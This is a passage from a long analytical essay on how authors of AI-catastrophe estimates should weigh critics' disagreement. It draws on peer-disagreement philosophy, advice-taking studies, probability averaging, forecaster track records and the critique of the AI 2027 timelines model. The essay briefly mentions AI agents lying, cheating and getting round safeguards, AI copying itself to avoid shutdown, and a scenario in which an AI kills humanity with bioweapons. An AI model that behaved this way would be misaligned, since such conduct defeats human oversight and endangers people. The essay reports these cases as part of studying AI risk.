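Quoting someone's past statements was useful because readers need to know how a critic's earlier predictions turned out, though a moderator trying to keep the discussion friendly might have discouraged it. But Alexander's reply doesn't fully answer Pinker's argument. AI systems can keep improving at mathematics and writing while remaining unable to design a new weapon without years of experiments. And Pinker's view of intelligence doesn't explain why the need for experiments would stop a system that can run them. If each had first had to summarise the other's position in terms the other accepted, they might have found sooner the narrower question of how much the need for experiments limits AI. They could then have looked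 for a crux, such as whether an AI system will develop an important new drug by a certain date with far fewer laboratory tests than human researchers need.

In his September letter, Pinker admitted underestimating how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to *哈佛大学心理学家*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Alexander had not yet written his letter, so his detailed arguments can't have prompted these concessions. Events seem to have influenced Pinker more than an opponent's reasoning did, as with several participants in the 2023 study. He still considered most scenarios of AI doom preposterous.

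On 23 November, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in a much longer article, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* It opens with the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. He cites Alexander's estimates of a one in five to one in three chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and mocks them by comparing them with betting odds on a presidential nomination. He also points out that *AI 2027* gave 2027, then about six weeks away, as the single most likely year, though he notes that its median dates were later.

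*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) awards points to each man in the style of the novelist. Robbins thinks they agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, and that they differ only about what kind of thing AI is. This leaves out an important difference of emphasis. According to IT之家, Alexander wants international agreements to slow AI down, while Pinker trusts careful safety engineering, with independent oversight and human control. Robbins also quotes Pinker calling Alexander's probabilities "moods with decimal points", an objection similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

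The letters reached far more people than the calls in the 2023 study, and they set out both positions at length. But they also gave both men an audience to satisfy and a public position to defend, and people in Tetlock's experiments thought less flexibly under those conditions. Parts of the letters were about whether Pinker had insulted Alexander, which has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

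In his first letter, Pinker suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions rather than audience votes. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so he and Alexander would have to bet on nearer-term events. They could use the questions from the 2023 study and write down beforehand how much each result would change their estimates of catastrophe. If they resemble the participants in that study, losing any one bet would change the loser's opinion only a little.

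## Deciding how far to change one's mind

An author and a critic can understand each other, run out of new arguments and still give very different estimates. The author then has to decide whether the disagreement itself is a reason to revise their estimate. Carlsmith faced this decision in 2023, after superforecasters who had reviewed his report put the risk of catastrophe at 1%. He had published an estimate of 5%, which had since risen above 10%.

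### When equals disagree

Philosophers usually start with the simpler case of two epistemic peers. Epistemic peers have the same evidence, and each thinks beforehand that, if they disagree, the two of them are equally likely to be wrong.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends watching a horse race. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other equally confident that Horse B did. Elga argues that each should now think the other just as likely to be right. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure of being right whenever they disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements she could be almost certain that she was the better judge, without ever seeing an official result. That would be absurd, because her only evidence would be that her friend kept disagreeing with her.

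Elga calls this the equal weight view, but it doesn't always mean meeting halfway. A person should ask how likely they would have thought, before working through the question, that they'd be right in a disagreement like this one. Suppose two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The one who got $28 can keep her answer, because she would have said in advance that a friend whose answer looks insane has probably made a mistake. But if the friend finds $28 equally insane, and each of them has been right in about half of such disagreements, they should give the two answers equal weight. A worried author and a sceptic who find each other's numbers ridiculous are in much the same position.

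The philosopher David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a rule he calls Independence. When deciding how much a critic's opinion should count, people shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind their own opinion on the same question. Otherwise an author who concludes that AI is dangerous could dismiss a critic just for denying it, and a novice could dismiss every expert in a field in the same way. An author may still discount a critic who read only the summary, or who has often been wrong about similar questions, because those reasons don't depend on who is right about the current question.

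Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis 80%, a peer gives it 20%, and the evidence supports 20%. If they split the difference, both end at 50%, although the peer's estimate was already correct. In another of Kelly's cases, two people give 70% and 90% when the evidence supports only 30%. They compromise on 80%, and it seems odd to call the result reasonable just because they averaged two mistakes. Kelly thinks a reasonable estimate depends on both the original evidence and what other people made of it, which he calls the total evidence view.

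He thinks that even people who are right shouldn't ignore their critics. He describes a mathematician who has found a valid proof and shows it separately to each of her colleagues, who all reject it. Although they are wrong, she should become less sure of the proof, because she can't be certain that the mistake isn't hers. And if all their rejections together should lower her confidence, the first one must lower it a little.

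Christensen replies that the advice to compromise covers only one piece of evidence, the disagreement. The pair who end at 80% have responded properly to each other, but they are still unreasonable because they misread the rest of their evidence.

For an author, the two positions differ less than they seem to. Kelly would let the person who read the evidence correctly change their mind less, but someone who misread it may feel just as sure. He also accepts that other people's opinions should outweigh the original evidence when that evidence is weak by comparison. If a reviewer says the author multiplied six numbers wrongly, the author can check the multiplication and, if it is right, keep the result. The author can't check a 40% chance that humanity would fail to recover from an AI disaster as conclusively, so on either view an equally competent critic's different number should count for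 a lot.

Philosophers still disagree about the equal weight view. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that many peers of those who hold the view reject it, so those who hold it seem obliged to doubt it. Christensen told 3:16 AM that he is significantly less confident in his position than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists accepted it, but he suspected he was still a bit more confident than the position allows. *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) concludes that if evidence of one's own fallibility should affect one's beliefs at all, it probably follows that one should move towards a peer who disagrees, but that philosophers still dispute whether such evidence should affect one's beliefs.

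### When it is unclear who is an equal

Elga tests his view on the case of two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of politics. They disagree about whether abortion is permissible and about related questions, such as whether people have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so even if Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it. Beth isn't her peer on this subject, and Elga doesn't require Ann to give Beth's opinion equal weight.

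One could object that Ann is assuming her views on souls and rights are correct, when Beth disputes those too, and that perhaps she should treat the whole cluster of issues as one disagreement. Elga answers that if Ann set aside her opinions on all of these issues, too little of her moral outlook would remain for her to have any view of Beth's judgement, so the equal weight view would give no answer.

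Disagreements about AI risk often extend to related questions. A worried author may think a sceptic is wrong about whether AI systems will have goals, whether people can switch them off and how far to trust theoretical arguments, and so expect the sceptic to be wrong about extinction too. The sceptic can reason the same way about the author, and both can then keep their original views. Elga accepts that people will defer most to advisers who already share their views on related questions. This is awkward for an author, because those reviewers are likely to share the author's mistakes and so have the least to add.

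The total evidence view lets Ann give Beth's opinion weight without first deciding whether Beth is a peer. But Ann would need to know what the moral arguments support, which is what she and Beth disagree about.

Both positions become more useful when the author divides the dispute into separate questions. Elga says that if Ann and Beth shared most of their outlook and differed only on abortion and a few closely linked issues, Ann might have to give Beth's view significant weight. An author and a sceptic may likewise share enough to respect each other's judgement on one premise. Most of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters concerned whether humanity would recover from an AI disaster. Having thought about neural networks helps little with that question, so Carlsmith had less reason to trust his own judgement over theirs on it than on how hard it is to make AI safe.

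### How people use advice

Psychologists study how people use advice by asking them for an estimate, showing them an adviser's estimate and letting them revise their own. They then measure how far each person moves towards the adviser's estimate. Someone who adopts it moves 100%, and someone who averages the two moves 50%.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards an adviser's estimate when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48%, slightly less than equal weight, when it suggested good advice. These are averages, and many people don't compromise at all but either keep their own number or adopt the adviser's.

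Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discounted advice relative to their own opinion. Giving an adviser less than half the weight is sensible if the adviser knows less, but in this research the weight the advice deserved could be calculated, and according to *Context of advice*, people gave it less than that. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one, so one silly remark in a long review may reduce the author's trust in a critic more than several good remarks increase it.

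According to the research summary in *Seeking advice*, averaging is usually the best way to combine estimates, but people do it only sometimes. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that participants in such experiments would have done better if they had taken more advice.

People seem to know how to average when their own opinion isn't involved. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though they received identical feedback about how accurate the estimates had been. An author who disagrees with a critic about a number could give both numbers to a colleague, without names, and ask for a combined figure.

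*Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* found that people who saw two, four or eight opinions at once heavily discounted the ones furthest from their own. An author with several reviewers may likewise treat a sceptic's review as an outlier, even after taking trouble to find a real sceptic. Expertise may not help, since *Receiving other people's advice* reports that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. They had better reason to, but someone who knows all the arguments for AI risk isn't necessarily better at judging how likely it is.

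These results may not hold everywhere. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) studied game-show contestants, who made high-stakes decisions in public. They gave advice relatively high weight, and averaging their estimates with the advice would have gained them almost nothing. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests that distrust can be a sensible habit outside the laboratory, where people who trust too easily may be harmed. An AI company's spokesperson may well deserve less than half the weight. Still, an author who moves only 10% of the way towards an informed critic with no obvious motive to mislead is probably giving the critic's view too little weight.

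### Averaging two probabilities

Suppose an author at 5% decides to give equal weight to a critic at 0.5%. The average of their probabilities is

(5% + 0.5%) / 2 = 2.75%.

The author could instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which are about 0.053 for the author and 0.005 for the critic:

√(0.053 × 0.005) ≈ 0.016, or a probability of about 1.6%.

Averaging the two probabilities makes sense if the author thinks either their own picture of the world or the critic's is right, but can't tell which. Suppose the two disagree because the critic expects governments to shut down dangerous AI systems in time. If the author thinks the critic has an even chance of being right about governments, and that the risk is 0.5% if so and 5% if not, then the total risk is the average, 2.75%.

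The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if both people are weighing the same considerations and neither has a distinct theory. Each may have overstated or understated the odds by some factor, so the best guess is halfway between their odds on a logarithmic scale.

The choice matters more when the critic's estimate is further from the author's. The next table combines an author's estimate of 5% with the estimates of three of Carlsmith's reviewers, treating Soares's "above 77%" as 77%.

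| Critic | Critic's estimate | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 2.5% | 0.01% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.75% | 1.6% |
| Soares | 77% | 41% | 30% |

If the author averages probabilities, even the most confident sceptic can only halve the 5% estimate, while including Soares's estimate multiplies it by eight. Always using this rule would therefore change the estimate much more in response to worried critics than to sceptics. If the author works with odds instead, including the estimate from Thorstad's review divides the 5% by nearly 500. An author should therefore decide which rule suits the disagreement before seeing the answer each one gives.

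Neither average is right if the two people have different evidence. For example, both might begin at 10%. The author then finds evidence that lowers the figure to 5%, and the critic finds unrelated evidence that lowers it to 0.5%. If they share their evidence, their combined estimate should be about 0.24%, which is lower than either reached alone.

Christensen gives a case in which averaging fails even though both people have the same evidence. He imagines being 92% confident of something, a little less than he would be if he didn't sometimes make mistakes. He then learns that a peer is 91% confident. Averaging would lower his confidence slightly, but he should become more confident, since the peer's answer suggests that he didn't make a mistake.

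### Carlsmith's reasons for moving only a little

Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat towards the superforecasters, but not heavily. He gave three reasons.

One reason was that the reviewers' written arguments hadn't moved him much. Kelly's view supports this, because the arguments are part of the evidence, and a low estimate with poor reasoning behind it deserves less attention. But Carlsmith was judging those arguments after reaching his own estimate of 5%, and people are lenient towards reasoning that supports their own conclusions. Elga says that the question of how far to change one's mind arises precisely when someone has heard the other side's reasons and doesn't find them compelling. If finding the arguments unpersuasive were enough to justify keeping an estimate, almost nobody would ever have to change theirs. Carlsmith could have asked someone with no stake in the answer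 to read the reviews alongside his replies.

Carlsmith was also unsure how much to defer to superforecasters' numbers alone, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. But he had no record on such questions himself, so the lack of evidence is a reason to be less sure of everyone's number, including his own, and not a reason to give his more weight than theirs.

Finally, he had already allowed for the fact that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does. If so, he was right not to lower his estimate again for the same reason. But outsiders can't tell how large this allowance was, because his six premises have no separate entry for it, and he may not have known its size himself. An author who doesn't record the size of such an allowance can use it as an excuse not to respond, however much others disagree.

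He also had more than one estimate to consider. The superforecasters' 1% was for a catastrophe by 2070. In a separate set of questions, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by then, which makes the combined chance 2.4%. The longer period may explain the difference. An author should move towards the estimate that matches the author's own question, which may not be the one people usually quote.

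### Counting the same disagreement twice

Carlsmith's last reason points to a common mistake. Suppose an author's own arguments suggest a risk of 11%. She guesses that informed sceptics would say 1% and gives their estimate one third of the weight. She averages the two in log odds, gets about 5%, and publishes that figure. A sceptic then sends her a review with an estimate of 0.5%.

She should go back to 11% and replace her guess of 1% with the real figure of 0.5%. This lowers her estimate from 5% to about 4%. If she forgets where the 5% came from and moves a third of the way from there to 0.5%, she counts the sceptics twice and gets 2.3%. If the review's figure had been 1%, as she expected, she would have had no reason to move unless the review contained a new argument.

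A critic's argument can also be counted twice. It may persuade the author to lower the probability of one premise, which closes part of the gap between their overall estimates. If the author then averages the critic's estimate with the old one, the argument counts once as evidence and again as part of the critic's opinion. The author should revise the premise first and then consider only the gap that remains.

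Several reviewers may also be repeating one source. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation almost all accepted a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was a coincidence, and thought the students had been especially impressed by the arguments they heard in person from their teachers. If someone believes a claim only because their teacher does, their opinion adds nothing to the teacher's, though Kelly doesn't think that people who follow a good teacher are unreliable.

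Elga accepts that if 99 peers have each considered a question independently, their answers should far outweigh one's own. But an author with twelve reviewers probably has far fewer than twelve independent opinions, and can better estimate the number by asking each reviewer where their estimate came from. If five of them mention the same book, the author can read it and give those five reviews roughly the weight of one. Agreement among peers also bears on what a person should believe, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so an author can easily overcount supportive friends who all learned about AI risk from the same people.

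### Whether track records settle whom to trust

If one group had clearly predicted AI better than the others, an author could lean towards that group's view. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* reports that choosing the best judges can beat a simple average, but only when there are enough data to identify them.

When the first questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament resolved, both superforecasters and experts in the field had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that happened on four tests, while experts had given it 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given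 8.6%.

One rough way to use this result is to treat all four tests as a single surprise. Someone who started at even odds on which group understood AI progress better should then move to

24.6 / (24.6 + 9.7) ≈ 72%

in favour of the experts. Counting the tests as four separate surprises would give a much higher figure, but it would be a mistake, since faster progress in AI would raise all four scores together.

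Across all the questions, though, the experts did no better than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, an expectation that turned out to be right about AI and wrong about hydrogen.

The most important finding for an author writing about catastrophe is that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. An author therefore can't use the scores to argue that good forecasters are more or less worried than others.

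A survey of a more worried group suggests the same. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Their median forecasts were close to the actual results on most tests of AI ability. But they expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Those who expected AI to be able to do every job by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later.

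AI progress in 2026 made most forecasters look too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He calculated that someone who allowed six to 18 months for events the leaders expected within six would have done pretty well.

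The biggest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. An AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most people, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

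Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued and the midpoint was wrong, which shows that averaging two possible trends can lead to a bad forecast. However, he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

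Company leaders have an interest in predicting rapid progress, but in this case progress was rapid, so an author should now give their forecasts of AI abilities more weight than many people did in 2024. That doesn't make the leaders good judges of safety. The superforecasters' poor record on the speed of progress also doesn't explain much of their disagreement with Carlsmith, because they already thought dangerous AI more likely to be possible by 2070 than he did. Even if they had been certain of it, the product of the probabilities they gave his premises would have risen by only a quarter. Most of the gap comes from what they expected to happen after an AI disaster, and nobody has a track record of forecasting that.

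Deferring to AI researchers as a group doesn't settle how far to change one's mind either. Richard Hanania points to a survey in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, a quarter put it at 25% or more, and the median was 10%. An author at 5% and a critic at 20% could each cite many experts.

### Evidence strong enough to overcome different starting points

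Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report on AI timelines, thinks people will never agree on subtle questions about which beliefs to start from. In *Science and speculation* (2026), she says science at its best gets round this because researchers collect evidence so strong that people reach the same conclusion whatever they believed at first.

Suppose the author thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, the critic thinks there is a 0.5% chance, and both agree that some result is 100 times more likely if it will than if it won't. If they see that result, each multiplies their odds of catastrophe by 100.

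| How much more likely the evidence is if catastrophe is coming | Author | Critic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 points |
| 10 times | 34% | 5% | 30 points |
| 100 times | 84% | 33% | 51 points |
| 1,000 times | 98% | 83% | 15 points |

Moderately strong evidence pushes the author and the critic further apart in percentage points, even though both are responding correctly. They come close to agreement only when the evidence is overwhelming. An author who sees the gap widen after a striking experiment shouldn't assume the critic is being stubborn.

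Scientists are slow to produce such evidence because they accept only some kinds of argument. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 the warming that human carbon dioxide emissions would cause, and Cotra reckons scientists took about another 80 years to reach a consensus. She still values these strict standards and has some sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on speculative probabilities. She fears that governments with looser standards would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful rules for AI.

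With AI, however, she thinks this caution has a serious chance of getting people killed, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In a METR trial, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down. When researchers tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design no longer worked, because programmers who didn't want to do their normal tasks without AI dropped out or changed what they worked on.

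Cotra nevertheless thinks scientists have a chance of agreeing in time to support serious technical standards, though she doesn't put a probability on it. People no longer argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision. Researchers have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or getting round safeguards, and rapid progress gives them more to study.

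One difficulty is that people who agree on what happened may still disagree on what it means. In the eight-week study of 2023, proof that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would have changed the median sceptic's estimate of the risk by a far larger proportion than the median concerned participant's. People may also interpret examples of agents that cheat differently. Cotra sees them as part of a growing case, while a sceptic may see ordinary software faults that companies will fix. Before such evidence can bring an author and a critic closer to agreement, both have to say how surprising it would be if the author were right and how surprising it would be if the critic were.

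### A procedure for authors

An author should make most of these decisions before opening the reviews, because it is much easier to find reasons to distrust a critic after seeing the critic's estimate. The author first writes down two estimates, one based on the arguments alone and one that also takes into account people already known to disagree. The author also writes down a guess at what each reviewer will say, to be able to tell later which responses are surprising and which the second estimate already reflects.

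The author then gives each reviewer a weight for each premise, with a reason that doesn't depend on the disputed question. Having studied how countries recover from disasters is a good reason for a high weight on Carlsmith's fifth premise, but a reviewer shouldn't get a low weight because he or she "doesn't understand why AI is dangerous". If the author has no independent reason to rank one reviewer above another, both should get equal weight. The author also chooses a rule for averaging and leaves a dated copy of everything with a colleague.

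After reading the reviews, the author corrects errors, settles definitions and revises any premise where an argument or new evidence was persuasive. The weights apply only after this, to the disagreement that remains. The colleague can do this calculation, since people are more willing to average two estimates when neither is their own.

The author records every change with its reason. One entry might be "Premise 5, from 40% to 30%, because of a reviewer's evidence on how countries recover from disasters". With Carlsmith's figures for the other premises, this would lower the total from about 5% to about 4%. The next might be "Total, from 4% to 3%, because two reviewers still disagree, with no new argument". Readers who accept the evidence but don't want to defer to the reviewers can then use the 4% figure. The author may depart from the written rule, but should record why. An author who promised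 to give a critic's view a third of the weight and then didn't move should explain what they have since learned about the critic, apart from the critic's answer.

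## Judging whether a consultation tested the conclusion

A written record of changes also helps people who took no part in the consultation. They can often tell from it whether any comment could have made a difference, though not how carefully the author read the comments. If none could have, the author collected opinions without testing the conclusion, however many reviewers answered.

### What an outsider can check

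Readers can start by looking for dated estimates from before and after the review. Carlsmith published both, so readers know he changed his mind, though the figures alone don't show whether he did so because of the reviewers or because of events. If an author publishes only a final figure, readers can't tell from it whether the estimate changed.

An unchanged estimate can be honest, because the objections may have been poor. It looks more doubtful if the author has conceded some of them. Suppose an author assigns a premise a 40% probability for three reasons, then admits that two of them were mistaken. If the probability stays at 40%, either those two reasons never supported it or the author hasn't adjusted the estimate to reflect the concession.

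A changed estimate can also mislead, because moving halfway to a sceptic's figure looks open-minded but can be a way to avoid discussing the objections. The warning sign is that none of the author's premises changed. In a dispute about a fact, the halfway figure may fit nobody's evidence. For example, if a reviewer reports a bug in a forecasting program, and fixing it would move the forecast from 2027 to 2029, then 2028 is the wrong output whether or not the bug is real.

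Reviewers can change a conclusion only if they see what it depends on while the author can still revise it. Someone who reads only a summary can't find a mistake in a spreadsheet, and someone who receives a draft the week before publication will mostly correct its wording. A consultation can also fail because every reviewer was already sympathetic to the conclusion. Readers can often detect this by checking whether any reviewer had doubted it before being asked. If the review led only to clearer definitions, extra footnotes and softer adjectives, the reviewers improved the text without testing the estimate.

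Readers also need to see dissent in the critic's own words, next to the author's reply. Otherwise the author can answer a weaker objection than the one the critic made. A reviewer can similarly record how its criticisms changed. After Anthropic planned changes to a risk report that METR (2026) had criticised, METR published its original review, an updated one and an appendix explaining the differences. Readers could see which criticisms Anthropic had addressed and which METR had dropped.

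Some of the people thanked in the acknowledgements may have read only one chapter, and others may have thought the conclusion was absurd. Authors can keep readers from counting them all as supporters by stating what each person read and, with permission, whether they agreed. Publicity often exaggerates their role by changing "commented on a draft" to "reviewed the report".

Finally, readers should notice whether the author answers critics' arguments or only explains why the critics might hold them. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two sceptics of doom predictions complain that talk of motives has displaced careful study of the risk. When AI developers express alarm, some people treat it as proof of danger, while others suspect that the companies want an excuse to spend less. Motives matter when readers have to take someone's word, for example about data that a company won't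 release, but much less when readers can check the claim themselves.

### The faults in the *AI 2027* timelines model

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published in April 2025, received extensive review. They said that hundreds of people had read the text, including Bengio, though some saw only parts. They also published the computer model behind their dates and offered to pay for criticism of it.

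The most detailed criticism came two months later from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. At first titotal was happy to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but responded because the scenario kept spreading. A less popular forecast with the same faults might never have attracted such a critic.

The model predicted when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. One version started from METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, here 80%, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The modellers set the horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025, doubling every 4.5 months. They gave about a 45% chance to a faster trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less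 time than the one before.

On that trend, the doubling times form a series with a finite sum, even if the doublings go on forever:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years. The starting value doesn't appear in the sum, so the time horizon of an AI that could do only a billionth of a second of work would become infinite on the same date. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most common date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

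A curve that later becomes absurd can still be a good approximation for a few years, and the modellers stopped using this one once the horizon passed a threshold. But titotal found little justification for choosing it over other curves. METR had only 11 data points. To show how little these narrowed the choice, titotal drew six defensible fits, which predicted a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

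The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research. Nikola Jurkovic, who built the model with Lifland, thought AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster from 2022 to 2024. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that research was already 66% faster than in 2022.

For another version, which they preferred, the modellers fitted a curve to AI systems' scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. According to titotal, the program never used this curve and instead used very different dates that the modellers had chosen themselves. Lifland replied that the curve had informed their choices. At first titotal called the write-up's account of this a falsehood, but later apologised for the word after finding that a table in the write-up listed the chosen dates.

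Another problem was a graph that two of the authors had shared online, which one of them called the scenario's prediction even though it didn't come from the model. Lifland compared it with runs of the simulation and agreed that it was not representative.

### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. In their first reply to titotal, they wrote that the criticisms would not significantly move their overall median. They later crossed this out and wrote that a significant move was plausible.

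According to their fuller response, the corrections moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in the time-horizon version with Lifland's settings. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing the bug titotal had found in the research-speed calculation accounted for nine months of the delay. The rest came from Johnson's points, other improvements the two critics had suggested, and a few small changes by the authors. The authors also accepted that their reasoning about the faster trend was underdeveloped, and Lifland agreed to remove one argument for it that seemed to point the other way.

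However, they kept the faster trend and decided that they should have given it more than 45%. They argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that no horizon can become infinite with finite computing power unless it grows faster than exponentially. In titotal's view, even a time horizon of a thousand years would require an extraordinarily powerful system, so there was no good reason to expect horizons to become infinite.

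They also disagreed about what such a model is for. According to titotal, its faults were so serious that nobody should base important decisions on it, and people should make plans that would work however AI develops. Lifland liked such plans, but said people still have to judge how likely different futures are. Someone deciding whether to start law school, for example, is making an assumption about AI even if they refuse to put a number on it. He thought a flawed model combined with judgement was better than judgement alone.

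By the standards above, this was a real test. The authors quoted the objections, answered them in detail and published the effect of the corrections, which was large and unfavourable to their headline. They were less open when Lifland put an updated model on the website without announcing it, for which he later apologised. The next model was a major restructuring, though the authors said some of titotal's points had helped them build it.

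### What criticism changed and what events changed

By November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030. Two co-authors had moved theirs from 2031, one to 2035 and the other to 2033. The critics shouldn't be credited with the whole delay, because the corrected model predicted a superhuman coder rather than strong AGI, and the authors adjusted its output by judgement. Lifland had also suspected, before critics found mistakes in the model, that it contained some, so his own median for a superhuman coder was already later than the model's, at 2030.

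Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* in response to news coverage of the later dates, to correct what they considered common misunderstandings. They published the history of their estimates, which had shifted gradually. Without such a history, readers could mistake an ordinary revision for a retraction, or miss a real retraction.

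The dates then moved earlier again in the spring of 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's date went from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason the two forecasters gave was a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements.

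In August, the same forecasters said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become slightly earlier still. They had changed their preferred method, partly because people disagreed so strongly about whether time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. This had been one of titotal's main targets, so the critique may have contributed to the change. The new method uses the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working at twice their normal speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take

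5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months.

That points to roughly spring 2028. Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on programmers' speed, time horizons and company revenue gave nearly the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if three people had made the forecasts separately. The authors admitted that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple version's result before he set his.

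They also compared the scenario with what had happened since, and judged that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Then, in November 2026, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of help from AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the report persuaded many people to expect faster progress. That month, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, now seemed likely in 2027 "after all".

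Kokotajlo's forecast has therefore moved almost back to the scenario's original date in response to events. The 2025 model is still flawed, because its program contained a bug that would have been there even if a superhuman coder had arrived exactly on the predicted date. The move also doesn't show that titotal's criticism was wrong, because titotal objected to the reasons for the predicted date and offered no competing one.

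### Whether a journal would have caught the faults

Hundreds of early readers had missed these problems, so one could argue that the authors should have sent the model to a journal first. A referee who builds models professionally would probably have asked how well this one reproduced the past. The authors admit that they didn't run that check on time horizons before publishing, and titotal exposed the main bug by running the research-speed calculation backwards. Nearly a million people had visited the website within weeks, and most of them will never have seen the corrections.

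But the medical reviewers described earlier missed most of the planted errors, and many referees don't run an author's code. Journal review can also take a year or more, which is a long time for a forecast about 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it was reasonable to publish the model as it was, because few people were trying to forecast AI at all and others could improve on their attempt. They pointed out that large corrections are normal in this field. For example, fixing one error in another well-known model had moved its median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

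A cheaper option would have been to pay two or three modellers with no ties to the project to run the code before publication. The bounty shows that $500 can buy useful criticism, though titotal did the work without knowing there would be a payment of that size. Paying earlier would have brought readers the correction along with the forecast.

### METR's review of a reassuring conclusion

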